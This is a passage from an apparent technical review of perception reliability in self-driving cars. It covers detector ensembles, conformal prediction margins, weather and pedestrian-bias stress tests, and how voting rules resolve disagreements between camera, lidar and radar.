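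The test was also easier than driving because its unfamiliar images contained no pedestrians or vehicles, so a competent detector should make few confident detections in them. The dangerous case in driving is an otherwise normal street with one person the network does not recognise. If the image also shows three parked cars, each with a score of 0.95, the uncertainty score is 0.05 even though the network has missed the pedestrian.

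*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents a dedicated monitor for video from a car's front camera. Its ensemble consists of monitors with different jobs rather than detectors. One learns what normal frames look like and raises its score when a new frame deviates from its prediction. Another tracks the relative motion of pairs of road users, and a third predicts where each road user will go. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, combines the scores over time.

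The monitors divide the work because each has known weaknesses. One that compares whole frames can miss a small, distant event because few pixels change, while one that tracks objects can fail completely if the detector finds no object to track. The combined system performed better than earlier methods on a large set of real traffic videos. Earlier evaluations had rescaled the scores by the highest and lowest values in each video, but Ji and colleagues did not. A car could not rescale scores this way on the road, because the highest score of a drive is not known until the drive ends. Their system is designed to detect events such as collisions and loss of control, so if the detector misses a pedestrian who is walking normally, the error may not raise any of the three scores.

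### Conformal prediction for boxes

Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty in a box's position by outputting an expected error for each coordinate, which needs calibration too. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) got better results on two sets of driving images from isotonic regression with a separate curve for each coordinate and class than with a single curve. Even a good fit does not guarantee how often the real object lies within the stated range.

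Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee under one main condition. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside labelled calibration data not used in training, for instance 999 detected pedestrians. For each pedestrian, the software calculates how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole person. It takes the 900th smallest of the 999 values, say 6 pixels, and enlarges every later pedestrian box by that amount on each side.

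For n calibration examples and an accepted error rate ε, the margin is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, in the sorted list. Here the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If the next pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the calibration examples, its required margin is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the probability that it falls within the first 900 is at least 90%. This guarantee does not depend on how the boxes were produced, so it applies to one detector or to the merged output of an ensemble. It also holds for a poor ensemble, but the margins must be larger.

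The guarantee in this form covers only detected pedestrians. If the ensemble finds 90% of pedestrians and the enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, only 81% of all pedestrians are inside a box. The developer can extend the guarantee to missed pedestrians by assigning each one an infinite margin. But if the ensemble misses more than about 10% of the calibration pedestrians, the 900th value is infinite, and no finite margin achieves the target.

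The 90% is also an average over all conditions. Suppose that 95% of the calibration examples come from dry weather and 5% from rain, and that a margin of 6 pixels is enough for 92% of pedestrians in dry weather but only 52% in rain. The average is then 90%, but on a rainy evening the margin is enough for only about half of the pedestrians. The guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same mixture of conditions as the calibration examples, which is not true on such an evening. New cameras, another city or an updated network can also break this assumption.

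Calibrating separately for rain restores the guarantee in rain, provided the car recognises rain reliably and the developer has enough examples. These examples should come from different encounters, not consecutive frames of the same few people. The developer cannot calculate a margin for conditions in which no data was collected, because there is no calibration set for them.

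## Tests with bad weather, unusual pedestrians and manipulated images

Most images in large driving datasets show clear daytime scenes, so a detector's average score is a poor measure of how well it handles fog, darkness or a half-hidden child. A stress test measures such cases separately. The tester takes labelled road images, gradually changes one condition, such as fog density, and measures how many objects the detector still finds at each level.

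For an ensemble, the tester also has to record which members miss each pedestrian, because the members' separate scores limit how much their misses can overlap but do not determine the actual overlap. If two detectors each find 60% of the people in a set of dark images, they may both miss the same 40% or miss entirely different people, in which case the affirmative rule would recover everyone.

### Artificial and real conditions

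In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) tested two convolutional detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, on the same manipulated images. They pasted a picture of one car model onto a country road and varied properties such as its sideways position, its distance and the image contrast. They chose 1,000 combinations using a number sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than random sampling. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right, while YOLO was weak on cars at the far left and less confident about distant cars. An affirmative rule, which accepts a detection from either network, could cover both blind spots. This supports combining architectures, although the test had only one car, one background and no pedestrians.

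Testers can control the severity of artificial changes exactly, and the labels from the clean image remain correct because blurring a photograph does not move the people in it. However, a fog filter may be a poor imitation of fog. Photographs taken in real fog avoid this problem, but if annotators label only the people they can see, the test leaves out pedestrians hidden by the fog and underestimates the misses.

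Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues published the best-known early benchmark using artificially corrupted images, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They applied many kinds of corruption to three standard image collections, including the Cityscapes street scenes, and the performance of standard detectors fell to as little as 30–60% of its original level. Retraining on images redrawn in different artistic styles made the detectors substantially more robust. They tested single detectors rather than ensembles, as did most researchers who later tested real weather.

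### Five detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained three YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American collection of driving scenes. They then tested all five, without further training, on real fog, snow, rain and darkness from another collection, ACDC. The table gives average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5:

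| Detector | Clear | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| YOLO11m | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| DETR | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Detection scores fell most at night for all five architectures, by 35% to 49%, compared with 21% to 27% in rain. Cars were easier to detect than people in every condition, and scores for cars fell by 22% to 34% at night.

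Mahin and colleagues do not report which people each detector missed, but their recall figures for night set a minimum for the overlap. Faster R-CNN found 39% of the people and DETR 31%. Together they found at most 70%, so at least 30% were missed by both. DETR therefore missed at least 49% of the people Faster R-CNN missed, which puts α at or above the break-even point for a majority vote. In clear weather, the same calculation sets no minimum, because the detectors found 59% and 55%, which add up to more than 100%. At night, a majority vote of detectors this weak would not help even if their errors were independent. Lowering the confidence threshold would find more people, but about two thirds of Faster R-CNN's pedestrian boxes at night were already false.

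Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by the share of their clear-weather mAP that they keep in bad weather. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%, but YOLO11m has the higher average score in bad weather, at 0.51 against 0.45. A developer choosing a member for the ensemble needs to compare these average scores. For the YOLO models, calibration error is also a poor guide to how many people they miss. At night, YOLO11m's calibration error fell slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014, while its score for people fell by a third.

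The training and test images differed in streets, cameras and mix of objects as well as in weather. YOLOv8n scored 0.66 for buses in fog and 0.54 in clear weather. Fog cannot have made buses easier to see, so the 23 buses in the fog images were probably easy to detect. A cleaner comparison would use images of the same streets in fog and in clear weather, taken with the same camera.

### Lowering the threshold in bad weather

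A detector misses some objects because their boxes score just below its threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false detections result from recovering such boxes with one detector, YOLOv8x. They set the threshold so that the detector missed at most 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36% at night. A separate threshold for night brought the misses back to 20%, but produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image.

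In real fog, rain, snow and sand, the same 20% limit led to between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image. Boxes around real objects were therefore much easier to tell from false ones in these conditions than at night. Taylor and colleagues tested only one detector, so it is still unclear whether a second would remove the false detections at night without also removing correct detections of people.

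They also propose choosing the threshold from the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose a missed object is as bad as λ false detections. If a box has a calibrated probability p of being real, dropping it costs λp on average and keeping it costs 1 − p. The software should therefore keep the box when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the rule keeps every box with a probability of at least 0.1. It works only if the probabilities remain calibrated in the current weather.

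More suitable training can recover much of the accuracy lost in fog. Taylor and colleagues list results for DA-Detect, a 2023 method that adapts a detector to new conditions without labels for them. On street scenes with artificial fog, it raised mAP from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of a reference detector trained for those conditions. The foggy images must therefore contain enough information for the higher score.

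In Oksuz, Joy and Dokania's driving experiment, a version of Faster R-CNN missed 58% of the objects in an unfamiliar set of road images, though only 13% of its boxes were wrong. When conditions change, missed objects can therefore be a much larger problem than false detections.

### Children, skin tone and darkness

An early audit, Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, confirmed this with eight newer detectors on 8,311 real street images. Annotators marked 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Darkness made both rates worse:

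| Detector | Adults missed by day | Children missed by day | Adults missed at night | Children missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 25.6% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| YOLOX | 10.8% | 40.8% | 17.8% | 54.9% |
| RetinaNet | 12.7% | 41.9% | 19.0% | 62.0% |
| MGAN | 27.9% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 69.0% |
| ALFNet | 26.5% | 49.4% | 65.1% | 83.1% |
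| CSP | 28.6% | 46.9% | 63.4% | 76.1% |
| PRNet | 34.8% | 56.9% | 72.6% | 93.0% |

The last four were designed specifically for pedestrians, but they performed worse than the general detectors. Li and colleagues did not count how often the detectors missed the same child. However, the weakest three, ALFNet, CSP and PRNet, missed so many children at night that a majority vote among them would miss at least 76%, no matter how their errors overlap. Faster R-CNN alone missed 34%.

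Judging by the percentages, only 71 children appeared in the night images, so the 34% has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction from sampling alone. The daytime gap is much more certain because it is based on 520 children. It also persisted when Li and colleagues reduced the number of adults to a fifth.

They suggest that detectors miss children because children are small in the image, but they excluded everyone less than 50 pixels tall and most people who were partly hidden. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.70-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 68 metres, and a 1.10-metre child is 50 pixels tall at 44 metres. The test therefore covered children only at shorter distances than adults, and detectors still missed more of the children. The test cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of having few children in the training images.

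Studies disagree on whether pedestrian detection varies with skin tone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled pedestrians in BDD100K as lighter- or darker-skinned and found that detection performance differed between the groups. Neither the time of day nor occlusion explained the difference. Li and colleagues also used BDD100K but found no significant difference on average. The detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned people. Three of the general detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people, whereas Wilson and colleagues' study is usually associated with a disadvantage for dark-skinned people.

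Li and colleagues point out that the earlier study used only two general detectors. Their own result is also limited because it covers only 789 dark-skinned people, of whom Faster R-CNN missed about 26. Excluding small and partly hidden people could also have removed many of the cases in which detectors differ. Neither study is enough to answer the question for a particular ensemble. Gender made almost no difference by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

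The rain results of Li and colleagues show how mixing image collections can mislead. Across all collections, rain raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate for adults only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.9%. Among light-skinned people, whose labels all come from BDD100K, it rose from 4.6% to 15.3%. The second comparison uses a single collection, but the percentages imply that it includes only 124 people in the rain.

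Li and colleagues did not label disability, which they considered hard to identify consistently from a car's camera, so their figures do not measure how well wheelchair users are detected. To test this, a developer would need labelled images of people using different kinds of wheelchair, from several angles and distances, and would need to check which members of the ensemble miss the same people.

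### Hidden legs and side views

Parked cars often hide a pedestrian's legs and leave the upper body visible. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured how such occlusion affects eight single detectors, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. For each of 17 body points, such as an ankle or an ear, they compared the detectors' miss rates when that point was visible and when it was hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a point on the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average. The increase was 12.2 percentage points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These differences do not isolate the effect of any one point, because a car that hides someone's ankles usually hides the knees as well.

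Every detector did worse when the legs were out of view, but by very different amounts. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate of YOLOv12-X by 32.9 points and that of Cascade R-CNN by only 6.4. Overall, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of people and MGAN missed 41.9%, so the images contained enough information to detect many of the people MGAN missed. Cascade R-CNN was trained on several large image collections before its final training on pedestrians, so its architecture may not be the main reason it missed fewer people.

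The miss rate for people seen from the side, as when crossing the road, was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. It was also higher for people standing with their legs together than for people whose legs suggested walking. These differences remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, so distance alone does not explain them. Such a shared weakness makes some pedestrians harder for all ensemble members to detect, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts coincident failures under that condition. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not count such failures.

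The confidence threshold had a large effect here too. The eight detectors missed between 1.2% and 15.1% of people with no threshold, and between 8.1% and 44.4% at a threshold of 0.5. So most of the people missed at 0.5 had received a box that the software later discarded. An ensemble might detect some of these people by merging its members' low-scoring boxes before applying a threshold, as weighted boxes fusion can. A vote on the members' final detections would not include those boxes.

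### Traffic signs altered to deceive networks

Unlike bad weather, an attacker can alter an image specifically to cause errors, sometimes so slightly that people hardly notice. An ensemble helps against this only if an image that causes errors in one network does not cause them in the others.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tested this with its three classifiers of traffic signs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, none of which detects pedestrians. The table gives the share of signs classified correctly:

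| Images | Best single network | Majority vote | Weighted soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, unaltered | 98.2% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| German signs, milder manipulation | 97.3% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| German signs, stronger manipulation | 56.8% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| Second collection, unaltered | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Second collection, stronger manipulation | 92.1% | 91.0% | 93.1% |

The weighted soft vote gives more weight to networks that made fewer dangerous errors on other images. Under the stronger manipulation of German signs, it scored 5 points higher than the best single network but 36 points lower than it did on unaltered images. The paper reports a gain of 15 points because it compares the vote with AlexNet, the weakest network. On the second collection, the majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone.

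The researchers also counted the most dangerous confusions, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, among about 6,300 strongly altered German signs. EfficientNetB0 made 118 of these errors, the majority vote 338 and the weighted soft vote 48. The majority vote made nearly three times as many dangerous errors as EfficientNetB0, even though it classified more signs correctly. This may be partly because the majority vote used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed.

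If the networks all processed the same altered images, the majority vote's errors mean that at least two of them failed together on 38% of the German signs, compared with about 2% before the manipulation. The paper does not specify which network the images were altered to deceive, so these figures do not measure how often images made to deceive one network also deceive another. Still, using three different architectures offered limited protection in this test. A vote among pedestrian detectors might be more or less reliable, because a detector also has to locate the object, and an attacker can hide a person just by suppressing the bounding boxes.

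### What another network can recover

If a scene with a pedestrian and the same scene without one produce identical images, every network gives the same output for both. It either misses the pedestrian or reports a phantom on the empty road, and adding members to the ensemble cannot change this. Usually the images are not identical but overlap statistically because of noise. Let D measure how well the two sets of possible images can be told apart, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. For any detector or ensemble that uses only the image,

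miss rate + false detection rate ≥ 1 − D

Suppose a person in the dark covers 256 pixels and is one grey level brighter than the background. If the camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels to each pixel, averaging over the 256 pixels reduces the noise to 0.5, so the person stands out by two standard deviations. Even when the location to check is known exactly, the best possible detection rule misses 16% of such people and reports a person in 16% of empty scenes. At twice the distance, the person covers 64 pixels, and both rates rise to 31%. If the person were ten grey levels brighter than the background, both rates would be practically zero at either distance.

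The affirmative rule can lower the miss rate below these values only by raising the false detection rate. Lowering both rates requires new information, for example from a longer exposure, brighter headlamps, more frames or a different sensor. In the example, averaging four frames would halve the noise if the noise differed from frame to frame and the person hardly moved.

Glare and blur can also remove information. When a low sun saturates part of the image sensor, a person and the wall behind them both become pure white. If a pedestrian 10 pixels wide moves 30 pixels across the image during one exposure, each pixel along most of the path records the person for only a third of the time, and the contrast falls to a third. Processing can recover some of the contrast lost to blur if the noise is low, but it can't recover any in the saturated area. A raindrop or dirt on the lens also affects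 every network that uses that camera. A second camera could help if its lens is clean.

If one network detects a person without producing many false detections, the image still contains enough information to find that person. By this standard, ordinary darkness leaves plenty of information about large, unobstructed adults. In Li and colleagues' night images, Faster R-CNN missed only 7% of them, while CSP missed 63%. Partial occlusion also leaves enough information for the better detectors. In both cases, combining two networks can help, but the stronger one alone may already provide most of the benefit.

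Differences in architecture seem most useful against blind spots that depend on an object's position or size, as in Dreossi and colleagues' test. They help less with weather that is absent from the training images. When Mahin and colleagues trained five architectures on the same clear days, every architecture's score for detecting people fell by at least a third at night. The much wider spread among Li and colleagues' detectors, which were trained on different images, suggests that varied training data matters more, although those detectors also differed in size and design. For a developer with three similar YOLO models trained on sunny streets, retraining one on labelled night images is therefore likely to help more than replacing it with a new architecture trained on the same sunny streets.

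## Experiments on disagreement between cameras, radar and lidar

When glare or darkness hides a pedestrian from a camera, radar and lidar may still detect the person because they measure the street in other ways. If they do, the software has to decide whether to brake based on contradictory results.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, but software has to infer distance from the image. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. Many thousands of echoes form a three-dimensional point cloud. Radar times the echoes of radio waves, and the change in their frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching or receding.

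| Sensor | Strengths | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Class, colour, text, light signals | Darkness, low sun, dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, by day or night | Fog, snow, spray, dark surfaces, dirt on the cover |
| Radar | Distance and speed, even in fog | Coarse outlines, weak echoes from people, stationary objects |

Cameras, radar and lidar duplicate each other only in part. If a car uses its camera to classify objects and its radar to locate them, neither sensor can fully replace the other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors, and attributes the term "incomplete multisensor redundancy" to *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, by Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020).

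### Where the data meet

Software can combine the sensors' data at three stages (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *MultiCorrupt*). Early fusion adds image information to the point cloud near the input, mid fusion combines feature maps inside a network, and late fusion merges the final bounding boxes from separate detectors.

Early and mid fusion can use weak evidence. If a person at dusk produces a faint outline in the image and three lidar echoes, a network that receives both inputs might detect the person even if separate camera and lidar detectors would each discard them. Late fusion misses such cases, but it is the only one of the three that combines separate detectors as an ensemble does, so a fault in one detector doesn't affect the other's boxes. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that developers have to test a single network that fuses all sensors as a whole, but may be able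 to test separate detectors one by one if their errors are nearly independent.

### Why sensors disagree

A disagreement does not always mean that a sensor has failed, and the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded sensor | Fog scatters the laser pulses before they reach a pedestrian | Give the lidar less weight |
| Misalignment | A bump has turned the camera by one degree | Recalibrate before merging |
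| Time delay | The lidar data are a tenth of a second older than the image | Shift all detections to the same moment |
| Different fields of view | A hedge hides a child from the bumper radar but not from the roof lidar | Ignore the radar's lack of a detection |
| Reflection | A guardrail reflects a radar wave and creates a phantom car | Check the position against other sensors |
| Class confusion | One detector labels a person on a scooter a pedestrian, another a cyclist | Keep one object of uncertain class |

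*Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues, 2023) lists miscalibration, differing sensor frequencies, and lidar data missing because of weather or faulty hardware among the common causes of disagreement between sensors. An alignment error of one degree shifts an object 50 metres away by 87 centimetres, more than the width of a pedestrian, so the two sensors' boxes no longer overlap. A delay of a tenth of a second shifts a person crossing at walking speed by about 15 centimetres and a car crossing at 50 km/h by 1.4 metres. In each case the merging software may fail to match two correct detections.

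### One conflict worked by Bayes' rule

When the camera's detector reports a pedestrian and the lidar's detector reports nothing, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a pedestrian by one ratio for each sensor. Each ratio is the probability of that sensor's output if a pedestrian is there, divided by the probability of that same output if the spot is empty.

Let the prior odds be 1 to 99. The camera detects 90% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm at 1% of empty spots. The lidar misses 20% of pedestrians and correctly reports nothing at 99% of empty spots. Then

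odds = (1/99) × (0.9/0.01) × (0.2/0.99) = 0.18

and the probability of a pedestrian is 0.18/1.18, or about 0.16. If fog raises the lidar's miss rate to 0.8, the lack of a lidar detection means much less:

| Lidar | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| No lidar, camera report only | 0.48 |
| Reports nothing, clear air | 0.16 |
| Reports nothing, fog | 0.42 |
| Also reports a pedestrian, clear air | 0.99 |

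The outputs in the second and third rows are identical. Software that does not recognise the fog would calculate 0.16 when the correct answer is 0.42. If the spot lies outside the lidar's field of view, the lidar's ratio is 1 and the answer is 0.48.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the sensors err independently, and the result can be too high or too low if they don't. Suppose that in clear air the lidar still misses 20% of all pedestrians but misses 80% of those that the camera misses, perhaps because parked cars hide them from both. The share of pedestrians that only the camera detects then falls from 18% to 12%, and the probability in the example falls from 0.16 to 0.11. If the sensors instead share half of their false alarms, a report from the camera alone is less likely to be false, and the probability rises to 0.27.

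Shared misses do the most harm when the sensors agree, because the software then has no disagreement to act on. Both sensors miss the same 2% of pedestrians if their errors are independent, and the same 8% in the example with shared misses.

### Rules for settling a conflict

The next table compares several rules for the same sensors, assuming that errors are independent and that fog affects only the lidar. The vote of three also uses a radar, which misses 20% of pedestrians in any weather and gives false alarms at 1% of empty spots.

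| Rule | Missed, clear | False alarms, clear | Missed, fog | False alarms, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Lidar only | 20% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| Brake if either reports | 2% | 1.99% | 8% | 1.99% |
| Brake if both report | 28% | 0.01% | 82% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 7.2% | 0.03% | 22.8% | 0.03% |
| Weighted by reliability | 2% | 1.99% | 10% | 1% |

Braking when either sensor reports a pedestrian misses the fewest people but nearly doubles needless braking. The three-sensor vote almost eliminates false alarms, but in fog it misses more people than the camera alone, because there it often needs both the camera and the radar to detect the person.

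The weighted rule uses Bayes' rule and the threshold from Taylor and colleagues, 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. At λ = 20, the software brakes when the probability exceeds 0.048. In clear air, it brakes on a report from either sensor. In fog, it ignores reports from the lidar alone, which halves the false alarms but causes a few more misses.

This rule depends on an accurate estimate of the sensors' condition. At λ = 4, the software would brake in clear air only if both sensors reported a pedestrian, but in fog it would brake even if the camera alone reported one. If it failed to recognise the fog, it would miss 82% of pedestrians instead of 10%. A higher λ, which is more suitable for people, makes the rule less sensitive to this mistake. At λ = 100, the software brakes for a report from either sensor in both clear air and fog.

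Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, allows software to assign part of the belief for each sensor to "unknown". Suppose the software assigns a belief equal to the sensor's detection rate to that sensor's output and the rest to "unknown". The camera gives 0.9 to "pedestrian", and the lidar in clear air gives 0.8 to "no pedestrian". The software multiplies the beliefs, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the remaining values to sum to 1. This gives 0.64 to "pedestrian", 0.29 to "no pedestrian" and 0.07 to "unknown". In fog, where the lidar gives only 0.2 to "no pedestrian", the value for "pedestrian" rises to 0.88.

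These figures are much higher than the Bayesian ones because they leave out the prior odds of 1 to 99. With a braking threshold of 0.5, the car would brake for every camera report but not for a report from the lidar alone, so its error rates would equal the camera's.

Lotfi Zadeh showed that discarding contradictions can also produce absurd results. If one detector gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "sign", and another gives 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "sign", the rule gives "sign" a score of 1. The discarded share, here 99.99%, shows how strongly the detectors contradict each other. When it is this high, the software should slow the car instead of acting on the rescaled answer.

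### Fusion networks with damaged inputs

Researchers test sensor fusion by corrupting the data from one or both sensors. Most of these tests use detectors that combine camera and lidar features inside one network, so they evaluate a single detector with two inputs, not an ensemble.

Two widely used benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, apply 27 kinds of corruption to established driving datasets. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), the benchmarks corrupt only the validation data, so detectors train on clean data. A version of the detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) averaged 63.1% mAP on nuScenes-C, 6.7 points below its score on clean data. Weather lowered its score by less than 3 points. The KITTI-C results in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) cover only cars, not pedestrians.

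Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five detectors with ten types of corruption at three levels of severity. They divided each detector's score on corrupted data by its score on clean data, so a value of 0.8 means the score fell by 20%. The score combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

| Detector | Darkness | Missing camera frames | Fewer lidar beams | Fog | Misalignment | Time delay |
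|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| SparseFusion | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| BEVFusion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| TransFusion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

In a test where each camera lost 20%, 40% or 60% of its images, the scores of four of the five detectors fell by no more than 5%. Reducing the lidar from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4 lowered scores by between 21% and 37%. These networks evidently rely mainly on the lidar, so the camera is a poor backup if the lidar fails.

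Misaligning the camera images by one to three degrees, in at most 60% of the data, reduced these networks' performance by 19% to 31%. Missing camera frames reduced it far less, even though both sensors were working in the misalignment tests.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) similarly found that all the tested methods did worse with a dirty camera lens than with missing camera images. A car that can sense a dirty lens might therefore detect objects better by switching that camera off.

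The effect of fog varied the most between networks. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute DeepInteraction's large loss to a design that lets camera and lidar features influence each other early and with equal weight, so noise from one spreads to the other. They attribute CMT's robustness partly to training with one sensor's data randomly missing. SparseFusion runs nearly separate detection branches for the two sensors. These explanations are plausible, but the five networks differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause.

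The fog losses in *MultiCorrupt* are also much larger than the weather losses in *DepthFusion*. The benchmarks simulate weather differently, and the *MultiCorrupt* fog reduces visibility to as little as 50 metres. Neither result shows how often the camera and lidar would miss the same pedestrian, because both benchmarks score only the fused output and average the scores over ten object classes.

### Mobileye's case for separate channels

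Mobileye argues that splitting its system into a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel greatly reduces the testing needed to demonstrate safety. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both channels fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testers could then test each channel for tens of thousands of hours instead of the whole system for hundreds of millions.

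Weast, then a Mobileye vice president, adds in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) that a sensing error is relevant to safety only if it prevents the car from complying with a formal safety model such as Mobileye's RSS, which specifies safe distances and responses. Missing a pedestrian on the far side of a fence would not count. This criterion reduces the number of relevant errors but does not make the remaining ones independent.

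Two channels cannot protect against both misses and false alarms at once, because an error in a single channel is always enough to cause one or the other. With three channels and a majority vote, either kind of failure requires errors in two channels.

A vote is harder to define when the channels output driving paths instead of a yes or no, because all three can differ. Mobileye's later scheme, Primary/Guardian/Fallback, handles this by giving the channels different jobs. The primary channel proposes a path, and the guardian checks whether it is safe. If the guardian rejects the path, the car uses the fallback's path instead. One error is never enough to cause a failure:

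- If the primary is wrong, the guardian can reject its path.
- If the guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the fallback can still supply a safe one.
- If only the fallback is wrong, the car follows the primary.

Any two errors together cause a failure, at least in the worst case, so the scheme depends on errors being independent, as a majority vote does.

Other designs have a similar structure. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design with two safety channels that use different kinds of perception and run alongside the normal channel. It notes that designs with only one safety channel cover fewer perception errors, and that some are sensitive to false alarms. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a fallback path without AI, which would at least avoid the errors that two neural networks can share when trained on similar data.

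### BMW's vote of three sensors

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One channel fuses data from all the sensors and normally drives the car. Separate camera, lidar and radar channels each check safety constraints. If at least two of these channels detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles Primary/Guardian/Fallback.

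In a simplified example with invented numbers, three sensors are tested on 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss zero, one and two of them. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails with a probability of about 0.000011. Demonstrating this directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, so the vote reduces the testing needed a hundredfold.

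The saving disappears quickly if the errors overlap. If the third sensor misses 10% of the pedestrians that the second one misses, the vote fails nearly 20 times as often as it would with independent errors. The 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this overlap, because the expected number of shared misses is only 0.2.

Werling and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. They therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for stationary objects, because an average over all traffic would hide this shared cause of failure.

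In their example, they also train the three channels on separately collected data. Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment with handwritten letters supports this precaution. Training two networks on different data lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.71 to 0.58, while changing the architecture had almost no effect.

### How dependence uses up the saving

The most detailed analyses of dependent sensor errors come from a group at the Technical University of Munich and Audi. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) note that strong gusts of rain and objects that reflect little can affect several sensors at once. They measure dependence by the correlation ρ between two sensors' errors, which nearly equals the error dependence α when errors are rare.

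In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) calculate how reliable each of three sensors must be if their vote may fail only once in a billion hours. They divide time into half-second steps, or 7,200 per hour, which allows a failure probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per step. If the sensors' errors are independent, the vote fails with a probability of about 3p², where p is each sensor's error probability per step, so p can be up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is one error per sensor in about 650 hours, which testers can check in roughly 1,000 hours of driving.

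With dependent errors, their model gives approximately

F = pρ × (3 − 4ρ/(1 + ρ))

as long as p is much smaller than ρ. Inserting several values of ρ shows how much reliability each sensor would need. The last column gives the hours without an error that would make compliance 95% probable under the 2017 method:

| Correlation ρ | Allowed errors per sensor | Test hours without an error |
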